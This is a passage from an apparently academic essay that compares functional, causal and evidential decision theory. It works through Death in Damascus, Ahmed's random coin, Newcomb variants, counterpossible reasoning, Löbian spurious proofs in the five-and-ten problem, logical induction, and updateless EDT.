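A causal theorist can accept all this and still object that the contents of box B are fixed. Both sides agree that the agent can't alter them, so the causal theorist asks why an agent who accepts this should choose as if she could. FDT's defenders answer that the agent's reasoning was an input to the prediction. Since they don't dispute that the contents are fixed, they have to show that the agent shouldn't base her choice on that fact.

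### Death in Damascus

Holding the prediction fixed gives clear advice in Newcomb's problem, but not in every problem with a predictor. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous among decision theorists, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo, and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

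In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death writes his appointments in advance and predicts people perfectly. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her the equivalent of $1,000:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An FDT agent imagines Death's appointment changing along with her decision. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, the cost of the journey, so she stays. EDT gives the same values, so an EDT agent also stays.

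A CDT agent uses one probability for Death's location in both hypotheticals. Let s be her probability that she will stay. Death is wherever she is, so s is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. Then

EU(stay) = 1,000,000 × (1 − s)

EU(flee) = 1,000,000 × s − 1,000

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she should flee. But once she expects to flee, staying is worth more. If she is certain of either act, CDT recommends the other.

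Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways she might stop. She could go on believing that she will stay while riding to Aleppo, or revise her beliefs until Death arrives. She could also give up after some number of rounds of revision and do whatever looks best then, or find a set of beliefs at which she no longer prefers either act.

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend the fourth, building on a model of deliberation by Skyrms. As Soares and Levinstein present Joyce's version, the agent regards herself as rational, so discovering that fleeing looks better makes her more confident that she will flee. This in turn is evidence about where Death will be. Her original probabilities ignored evidence that was freely available to her, so she should update them and calculate again before acting. If she never jumps straight to certainty, she ends up where the two expected utilities are equal:

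1,000,000 × (1 − s) = 1,000,000 × s − 1,000

s = 0.5005

She then gives staying a probability of 50.05% and fleeing 49.95%, and values each at $499,500. This answers the objection that CDT keeps changing its advice, because only the result of full deliberation counts as advice.

The same procedure gives a fairly sensible result in Joyce's Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion would shoot, compared with one in ten without it. Soares and Levinstein set the value of shooting at −30 with the lesion and 10 without, and the value of not shooting at 0. On the population figures alone, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so an agent who is sure that she will shoot values shooting at about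 −16.7. She reaches equilibrium when she is about 32% likely to shoot, which puts her probability of having the lesion at 0.25. She has then used her choice as evidence about whether she has the lesion, even though CDT keeps that fact the same in both of her hypotheticals.

According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce permits the agent to choose any of the acts that are tied at equilibrium, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe, not what to do. Soares and Levinstein assume that she picks an act using some device whose odds match her probabilities, such as a mental coin toss. Death can foresee the result, so she dies either way. She also pays for a pointless journey about half the time, and so loses $499.50 on average.

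### Paying for a random coin

Now suppose, as in a case from Ahmed, that someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if she flips it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival.

In a CDT agent's hypothetical for buying the coin, the toss has an even chance of sending her to each city, while Death's location stays independent of all her options. The value is therefore the average of staying and fleeing, less the price:

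EU(coin) = 0.5 × EU(stay) + 0.5 × EU(flee) − 1 = 499,499

For every value of s, the better of staying and fleeing is worth at least their average, $499,500, so she never buys the coin. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the equilibrium value as $500,500, but their figures yield $499,500.) An FDT or EDT agent values buying the coin at $499,499, staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, so it buys the coin.

The CDT agent knows that without the coin, Death will be wherever she goes, and that the coin would give her even odds of survival. But she compares her acts as if she already had those odds. In Newcomb's problem, she can defend a similar gap between her beliefs and her hypotheticals by saying that hypotheticals only have to rank the acts correctly. Here the ranking is the problem, because it leads her to turn down an even chance of a million-dollar outcome to save a dollar.

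Many causal theorists don't accept this criticism. Schwarz says that most of them would deny that CDT goes wrong in Ahmed's case, and that he knows of no case where a properly stated CDT gives a problematic verdict. A causal theorist could point out that whichever city Death has written down, going to the other one for certain beats tossing a coin, but this doesn't rule out the coin. Insuring a house also turns out not to have been the best choice, whether or not the house burns down. Insurance makes sense when the agent can't tell which option will turn out best, and Death ensures that she can't tell which city to choose.

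Another defence is to treat the purchase as a separate decision, made before she picks a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the rule of maximising expected utility applies only to options the agent can adopt at once, and going without the coin and then riding to Aleppo is a sequence of two choices. If she asks only what would happen if she declined, she can foresee that she would go wherever Death expects her, so declining is worth about nothing and CDT recommends buying. (This argument fails if she is already almost certain that Death expects her to buy, since he would then have had to guess which city she would go to.) But it would be strange for the coin's value to depend on whether the seller arrives before she starts choosing a city or while she is choosing.

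Soares and Levinstein admit that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, and they devised Death on Olympus to rule out such escapes. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is now worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus she first gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The payoffs are

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
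|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities beat Olympus in every column, so by CDT's standard they dominate it. Every orthodox version of CDT therefore forbids the climb, and a CDT agent dies in one of the cities with nothing. An EDT or FDT agent climbs, meets Death at the top and gets 500. No coin is involved and the agent makes a single choice, so neither randomising nor splitting the decision helps. A causal theorist has to call the climb irrational even though the agent knows she will gain something only if she climbs.

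### The argument from riches

On average, one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with $990,000 and two-boxers with $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difference the main rationale for one-boxing. Causal theorists traditionally answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Howard Sobel argues that two-boxing remains rational even if the prediction is certain to be accurate, because a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes.

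Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a bad theory can do well on some problems. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which chooses the act whose name comes first in the alphabet and does well if a predictor rewards exactly those who follow it. But we know on other grounds that this rule is bad, whereas the irrationality of one-boxing is the point in dispute and can't be assumed. They also think Newcomb's problem differs because its predictor doesn't care how agents reach their decisions. The predictor "punishes two-boxers", in their words, and anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box.

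Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A mind reader who pays people for following EDT sets an unfair problem, and so does one who pays people now for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that their definition isn't yet exact. For example, if someone punishes everyone who does the same as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses and others can win, even though the punishment depends only on what each of them does.

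Schwarz argues that the word "depends" makes the definition of a fair problem useless as a neutral test. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will call that the right standard. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. He identifies one reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but says it is tailored to FDT.

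He also disputes that FDT agents do better at all, since this depends on what we compare. The transparent Newcomb problem shows how both sides can claim success:

| | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 (1% of the time) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |
| FDT agent | $1,000,000 (99% of the time) | $1,000 (1%) | $990,010 |

The CDT agent does at least as well as the FDT agent in each situation, but the FDT agent does far better on average because she is usually in the better situation. In an exchange below his post, Schwarz says he would test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. That test favours CDT here, but he admits he can't prove that it is the better test.

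His Procreation case is meant to show FDT agents doing worse even on their defenders' terms. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Say that a life with children is worth 60 to him, a life without them 100 and not existing 0, and let f be the probability that his existence depends on what FDT outputs. Then

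EU(children) = 60

EU(no children) = 100 × (1 − f)

FDT tells him to have children if f is above 0.4. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and a life worth 100. One commenter replied that no FDT agent could face this choice if all his ancestors also followed FDT and each existed only because his father chose to have children. The first of them would have had no such reason to have children, so the line would never have begun. Schwarz answered that he hadn't meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A defender of FDT can still say that the CDT agent does well only because his father didn't decide as he does, though the son is choosing about his own life, which he already has.

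The argument from riches is more convincing for the random coin than for either of these cases. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that she never had the chance to win a million. In Damascus, half of those who use the coin survive and all those who refuse it die, but nobody can say that Death treated the buyers better, because anyone can buy the coin for a dollar.

### Profitable dispositions and rational acts

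Schwarz's main answer to the argument from riches is that a disposition can benefit the person who has it without making each act it produces rational. A person known to be incapable of giving in to blackmail will rarely be blackmailed. It doesn't follow that she acts rationally if a blackmailer misjudges her and she lets him ruin her rather than pay him a dollar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a similar position. A rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box. If she doesn't, she has prepared badly, but CDT's claim is about what she should do in her present situation. Two-boxing can be rational in that situation, even though a fully rational person would have cultivated the disposition and then freely taken one box.

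Schwarz adds that an engineer who wanted agents to resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins could give CDT agents different preferences instead of using FDT. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, both twins get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, their combined sentence is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the twin confesses, it is 10 years either way. Silence is now never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. Schwarz thinks evolution may have favoured cooperation in this way, and for a world like ours he would build agents that follow CDT and care about others. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but situations like it practically never arise.

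This explains why people might cooperate and keep promises without following FDT. It can't show that a selfish agent should confess, because it works by making her less selfish. The distinction between acts and dispositions doesn't help with the random coin either. An agent can buy the coin without having been disposed to buy it before Death wrote down his appointment. She believes the purchase itself raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

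### Newer arguments for CDT

Some recent defences of CDT rest on general features of choice rather than on verdicts about predictors. One, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Andrew Bacon's (2022) argument from *actual value*, roughly the good that an act would in fact bring about. Bacon holds that the expectation of actual value should guide action, and shows that only CDT maximises it.

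A small example shows why news value can't be such an expectation. Suppose an agent thinks two descriptions of her situation are equally likely. On the first, box B is full and she has a 90% chance of one-boxing. On the second, it is empty and the chance is 10%. The news value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 on the first description and $0 on the second. If she averages the two descriptions, the probability that she one-boxes and the box is full is 0.45, and the probability that she one-boxes and it is empty is 0.05. The box is then 90% likely to be full conditional on one-boxing, so the news value of one-boxing is $900,000. The expectation of a quantity fixed by the facts would be halfway between its values on the two descriptions, as the expected amount of money in the box is, at $500,000. An evidentialist can answer that she never claimed to estimate such a quantity. The argument also seems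 less damaging to FDT, because Soares and Levinstein's version averages over hypotheses about what would follow from each output. A functional theorist could say that what would follow is the actual value that matters.

Michael Nielsen (2024) argues, according to the encyclopedia, that only CDT respects the value of information. An evidentialist who would pay to be blindfolded before the transparent boxes clearly doesn't respect it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents also never assign information a negative value. An agent who chooses whole policies can always choose one that ignores what she sees, so looking can't make her best policy worse unless someone reacts to her looking. If they are right, Nielsen's argument counts more heavily against EDT than against FDT.

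Cases in which an agent has information about the future have also raised doubts about CDT. Huw Price has proposed a blend of evidential and causal theory for agents who know in advance how a chance event will turn out. Gallow argues that CDT can handle such cases on its own. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, he defends a theory that gives the agent, in addition to her probabilities and desires, functions that measure each act's causal powers at each possible world.

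In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) raises a problem for EDT that doesn't depend on correlated choices. Vassend describes ordinary situations in which the best act is clearly one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants. CDT can represent such a situation, but on EDT an act that the agent thinks has no influence on the outcome is never optimal. Vassend observes that sophisticated evidentialists, such as Eells with his tickle defence, in effect condition on whatever accounts for a misleading correlation. This looks like a good answer to the charge that EDT keeps too many correlations, but conditioning on common causes doesn't help in the situations Vassend describes.

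An evidentialist might object that EDT only says how to choose given certain conditional probabilities, not where those probabilities come from. Vassend replies that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, EDT and CDT no longer differ. People often have no precise probabilities to start from and must reason their way to a choice. A full theory of rational action should also explain why one act is better than another. An evidentialist who reaches the right probabilities by first working out what causes what has relied on causal knowledge, even if it doesn't appear in her formula.

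## Where the functional graph could come from

In every FDT calculation so far, someone who already knew the full setup drew the arrows from the agent's decision function to a prediction, a twin or Death's appointment book. An agent outside a thought experiment would have to work out where the arrows go for herself.

### What each agent could learn from records and trials

An EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem can use the records of earlier players to estimate the probability that the opaque box is full, which is 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes. A CDT agent can learn the effect of her act from a randomised trial, if the predictor can't foresee the assignments. If half the players were disposed to one-box, about half the opaque boxes will be full in each group, and the trial will show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

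An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if her decision function had a different output, but no experimenter can make a function return a value that it doesn't return. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she could find out. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem" and think that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

An experimenter can at least replace whole programs. Suppose two machines run the same program and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other machine gets nothing. When the experimenter replaces the program in just one machine, that machine earns $1 more if the new program defects than if it cooperates, which matches the physical reading of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If she loads the same new program into both machines, each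 earns $2 if the program cooperates and $1 if it defects, which matches the logical reading.

Both trials are ordinary causal experiments, but they support opposite choices. Before the agent can say which one shows what would follow from a different output, she must decide that the two programs' outputs would change together, which the data can't establish.

CDT's graph has a related difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors rather than one node labelled "act". If the machine might overheat, and some choices take more computing than others, a model with one node for the act omits the parts that heat up. But they think a graph for FDT is much harder to build. The agent has to identify algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise her own even when someone has disguised it or written it in another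 programming language.

The graph must also cover opponents who are not exact copies of her. Suppose her opponent in the same prisoner's dilemma does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If his act depends on her function's output in this way, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so she should cooperate. To get these numbers, she needs a graph with an arrow from her function to his act and a separate source of randomness. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to produce such a graph, especially when the opponent relies on a rough model of her and his program never refers to hers.

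### Supposing what cannot be true

A *counterpossible* is a subjunctive conditional whose antecedent is logically or mathematically impossible. If the agent's function outputs one-boxing, then "if it output two-boxing, box B would be empty" is a counterpossible. On the nearest-world analysis, a conditional is true by default when its antecedent holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible is true, including "if it output two-boxing, box B would be full".

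An agent who put these conditionals into Gibbard and Harper's formula would give all four payoffs in Newcomb's problem a probability of 1 under two-boxing. She would add them up and value two-boxing at $2,002,000, twice the most the boxes can hold. Conditioning doesn't help her either, because if she knows all logical truths, she gives every output except the actual one a probability of zero.

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, as when they suppose there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this precedent counts against FDT, because mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would contain a round square.

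In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to picture the nearest impossible world. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have no atoms or electrons. If every hypothetical about a different output describes a world like that, they are all equally worthless and the agent can't rank them.

FDT needs a more limited supposition, in which the output changes and the prediction changes with it, but elementary arithmetic stays the same. Schwarz doubts that the resulting probabilities would obey the laws of probability, because the agent would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and also of something those axioms rule out.

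Kocurek answers this worry in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the usual ordering of worlds by nearness, and others add nodes for non-contingent facts to causal graphs. Kocurek prefers to treat a counterpossible as a shift in what its words mean. For example, we evaluate "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" by using "planet" in its older, wider sense, without supposing that anything impossible happens.

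Kocurek then distinguishes the "not" in the agent's thinking from the "not" a theorist uses to describe her. Under an odd enough supposition, she may be certain of what she would express as "A and not A", because she uses "not" in an unusual way. The theorist still gives zero probability to A being both true and untrue in the theorist's own sense, so the agent's probabilities remain coherent.

This removes the incoherence, but it doesn't determine which arrows belong in the graph. An agent who reinterprets "the output of my function" to stand for two-boxing still has to decide whether to reinterpret "the output of the predictor's simulation" too, and FDT's advice depends entirely on her answer. Kocurek admits that the space of possible interpretations is vast and that this isn't a complete theory. Kocurek suggests, among other things, letting artificial agents learn which orderings or graphs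 earn them the most utility in typical situations. But what such an agent learns would depend on whether its training changed its twin's program along with its own, as in the two trials.

### Does the supposition have to be impossible?

"My decision function" can be read in two ways. It can name the particular function the agent in fact computes, whose outputs could not have been different, or it can describe whichever function she computes. Similarly, if the winning lottery number is 7, the number 7 could not have been 8, but a different number could have won. On the descriptive reading, "if my decision function output two-boxing" supposes only that she computed a different function, which is possible.

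Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading is arguably enough for FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits human beings, who don't know which function they compute. An agent needs the impossible reading only if she is certain which function she computes and would remain certain while supposing that it had a different output. Kocurek can imagine someone becoming that certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Such certainty is more realistic for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and FDT's proponents had such agents in mind from the start.

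This narrows the problem considerably, but it helps more with predictors than with twins, as did the earlier proposal to suppose a different decision function. The descriptive reading makes the supposition possible but doesn't determine what else changes with it.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a method that needs no graph. It treats the whole environment as a program E that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A that computes a policy. It then searches for proofs, in a standard theory of arithmetic, of sentences of the form "if A outputs this policy, E outputs that outcome". If the environment contains copies of the agent, a proof about E will account for them, however well they are disguised.

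The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the policies in order and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome.

In retro blackmail, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million by paying, and losing $150 million by refusing after the virus is out. The procedure first looks for an action that provably leads to losing nothing. It finds no such proof for paying, since an agent who would pay gets blackmailed. It finds one for refusing, because the copy that the researcher studied would also refuse, so he would never release the virus. The procedure therefore returns "refuse", which neither CDT nor its updateless variant does.

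No real machine could run this procedure, because it has to determine whether a proof exists even when the search would never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not provide a practical method. A more serious limit is that the procedure classifies a policy as good only if a good outcome provably follows from it, which rules out most situations involving chance.

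They also use a game from Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and this procedure each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the procedure is a superb predictor and writes 9. The procedure predicts this, finds that the best it can provably get is $1, and writes 1. The human can't simulate the procedure but gets $9 by reasoning correctly about how it would respond. A graph would have the same trouble, because each player's choice depends on what the other would do, and someone has to decide which way the arrow between them points.

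### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can go wrong even when an agent only has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this as the five-and-ten problem. Let A be the agent's program and U the program that pays her. She looks for proofs of sentences of the form

"If A outputs 5, then U pays x, and if A outputs 10, then U pays y."

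When she finds one, she takes the $5 if x is larger than y and the $10 otherwise. Now consider the sentence S:

"If A outputs 5, then U pays 5, and if A outputs 10, then U pays 0."

The trouble comes from Löb's theorem. If a theory of arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0 and takes the $5.
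2. If she takes the $5, S is true. Its first half is true because U does pay 5. Its second half is true because she doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false antecedent is true.
3. So if S is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only facts about programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

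No step contains a false statement about the money, but S is true only because she acts on it. The mistake is to treat a proof that you will do something as a reason to do it. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* isolates this mistake with a program that chooses between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100. The program chooses death if it can prove that it will choose death, and coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, it chooses death.

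Step 1 is weaker than it looks. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument treats the existence of a proof as if it meant the agent's search would find it. A correct sentence, which states that taking the $10 bill pays 10, has a short proof directly from the definition of U. If the agent finds that proof first, she takes the $10, so S is false and has no proof.

So the result depends on the order in which she searches. Looking for the shortest proofs first may not protect her from spurious ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict. Non-spurious proofs about a complicated world may well get longer. Someone else could also control the order. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent checks any proof it is given and acts on it if it is valid.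 A malicious proof searcher then gives it a valid proof that the worse act is best.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the trap because it starts from the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it first checks whether either act provably leads to $10. If arithmetic proved that taking the $5 leads to $10, the procedure might take the $5 because of that proof and get only $5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, this can't happen, and the procedure finds the proof that taking the $10 leads to $10.

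More generally, according to work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the procedure can never prove that it won't choose a given policy, because such a proof would make it choose that policy. It gets sensible hypotheticals by making sure that it can't foresee its own choice.

This protection covers only the procedure's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the procedure to advise a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment that gives 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. It can be proved in arithmetic that the program never outputs Medium, so any claim about what it would get if it did output Medium is also provable, including that it would get 3. The procedure may therefore name Medium as the best policy. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should do, since a rock with "Low" written on it behaves the same way.

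### Probabilities for unproved sentences

To handle chance, an agent needs degrees of belief in mathematical sentences that she can't yet prove or refute. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called *logical induction*, which works like a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

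The price of every provable sentence therefore tends to 1 and that of every refutable one to 0, and prices reflect patterns long before anyone finds a proof. If nobody can feasibly predict the digits of pi, for example, a share in "the trillionth digit is a 7" will cost about 10 cents until someone works the digit out. An agent who uses these prices as probabilities can know all the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure what her own program will output. Each output she hasn't ruled out has a probability above zero, so she can condition on it.

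But nothing guarantees that her conditional probabilities are sensible. Suppose she faces the five-and-ten choice every day and her prices imply that taking the $10 bill would pay nothing, so she takes the $5. A bet on what happens if she takes the $10 is called off whenever she doesn't take it, so a trader who believes the absurd price never loses money on it. *Embedded Agency* notes that uncertainty can make such hypotheticals well defined without making them reasonable. An agent who is only 95% sure that she is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that 95%.

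An obvious remedy is to make her experiment. If she takes a random act 1% of the time, the bets about the $10 bill pay out and the absurd price disappears. In the prisoner's dilemma with two machines, however, experimenting brings back the dispute between CDT and FDT. Suppose both machines normally defect, and each cooperates on a random 1% of rounds. If the machines pick those rounds independently, then in the rounds where one cooperates, the other does so only 1% of the time:

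EU(cooperate) = 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.02

EU(defect) = 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

Based on the record, the machine should keep defecting. If both machines draw on the same random source, they always match, and the record shows $2 for cooperating against $1 for defecting. Logical induction can be applied to either record, but it can't be used to determine which kind of experiment shows what depends on the machine's output.

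### Which function does a calculator compute?

MacAskill thinks there may be nothing for such an agent to discover. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he imagines a foreign calculator that displays the same digits as ours but has a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might add the numbers and then reverse the sign, or "−" might mean "positive" in that country, in which case the calculator does exactly what ours does. He holds that there is no further fact about which function it "really" computes. On his view, there is therefore also no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one-boxing on one reading of the predictor's symbols and two-boxing on another.

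The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. However we read the foreign display, it would show something different if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. We can give the sum its own node, with an arrow to each display and a change of sign along one arrow. Similarly, suppose a predictor's simulation prints "both" when the agent would take one box, and the predictor fills box B whenever she reads "both". The box's contents still depend on the agent's function in the same way. FDT requires the two outputs to vary together, but they can be written in different notations.

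MacAskill raises a harder version of the problem. On most accounts of computation, a physical process computes a function if we can pair its states with the steps of the computation. If we have enough freedom in how we pair them, very many processes compute very many functions. Some part of the US economy might happen to compute the agent's decision function. In her hypothetical for two-boxing, the economy would then change along with the prediction, and the change in the economy could outweigh the money in the boxes.

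A natural restriction is that the pairing must also hold for inputs the process didn't receive. A calculator passes, since it would have given the right answer to other sums too, but a match with the economy that someone noticed after the fact would probably fail for other inputs. This rules out the silliest cases but doesn't guarantee that only one function is left.

A defender of FDT might instead treat the graph as part of the agent's beliefs. EDT already lets her use her own prior probabilities, and FDT would let her use her own view of what varies with her reasoning. Anyone who thinks that minds are computations already needs facts about which computation a brain performs, so FDT's need for such facts wouldn't be a new problem for her. But two FDT agents with the same evidence and goals could then draw different graphs, and one could take one box while the other took both, without either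 being wrong by FDT's standards.

### How alike two procedures must be

Even if we always knew which function a system computes, few pairs of agents would compute exactly the same function on the same input. FDT's graph has a separate variable for each combination of beliefs, graph and observations. A twin with one extra childhood memory has slightly different beliefs, so her output is a different variable from the agent's. Soares and Levinstein say that whatever the right theory is, copies of a function must vary together on the same input, and good approximations should too.

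In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the same issue from the other side by asking whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may hold its answers to other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. Take a purely selfish agent who could quietly keep $10 that a friend has forgotten lending her. Nobody has predicted what she will do. But suppose that, on her graph, if her function kept the $10, its probability of refusing to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, which she also expects to face, would be 0.001 higher. With the earlier figures, refusing to pay the driver costs her $979,010 more than paying does. Keeping the $10 therefore costs her about $979 in expectation, so FDT recommends returning it.

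If she holds all other answers fixed, this odd result goes away, but so does her reason to cooperate with the twin who has an extra memory. The calculations in FDT's favour hold different answers fixed in different cases. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent changed the output for one utility function and held the other fixed, though the same theory produces both. An imperfect predictor's model, by contrast, was assumed to change with the function it imitates. Both choices are plausible, but they don't follow from a common rule.

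### Doing without the functional graph

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses only variables that an experimenter could set. It represents agents with structural equations and proposes a "personal decision theory", on which an agent maximises a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility. It judges a decision theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for example through education, and shows that personal decision theory does best under certain assumptions. This method resembles the trial in which an experimenter loads the same program into every machine. It compares theories without supposing anything about impossible outputs, but an agent already in front of the boxes may ask why the effects of educating everyone should guide her.

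MacDermott and colleagues offer the most promising alternative, updateless EDT, which needs no logical graph. An agent who follows it doesn't have to settle which algorithm she runs or who else runs it, because evidence about what she decides is already evidence about what similar agents decide, whatever notation they use. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent has to be updateless. Intuitively, an updateful version of FDT disagrees with ordinary EDT about XOR blackmail, which they regard as an uncontroversial case.

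Such an agent also handles the cosmic ray problem. A ray changes what she does but not the rule she would otherwise have followed, so a rule of taking the $100 is no evidence of a ray. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, that rule is worth about $99.999 and a rule of taking the $1 is worth about $0.999. This removes one of the two cases meant to refute EDT, the other being XOR blackmail.

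Her data are hard to collect, though, because a decision rule specifies what someone would do after each possible observation, and a player's act shows only their response to the one they made. In the transparent Newcomb problem, 99% of those who would take both boxes on seeing them full see an empty one instead, so the records seldom show the response that the predictor acted on. She would have to read the players' source code, or guess their rules from what they do elsewhere.

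She must also give every rule she considers a probability above zero. A person who is unsure of her own rule can do this, but an artificial agent that has worked out its rule from its own code gives every other rule probability zero, so conditioning on any of them is undefined. By Kocurek's argument, an agent that knows this much about itself is also the kind for which FDT has to suppose something impossible.
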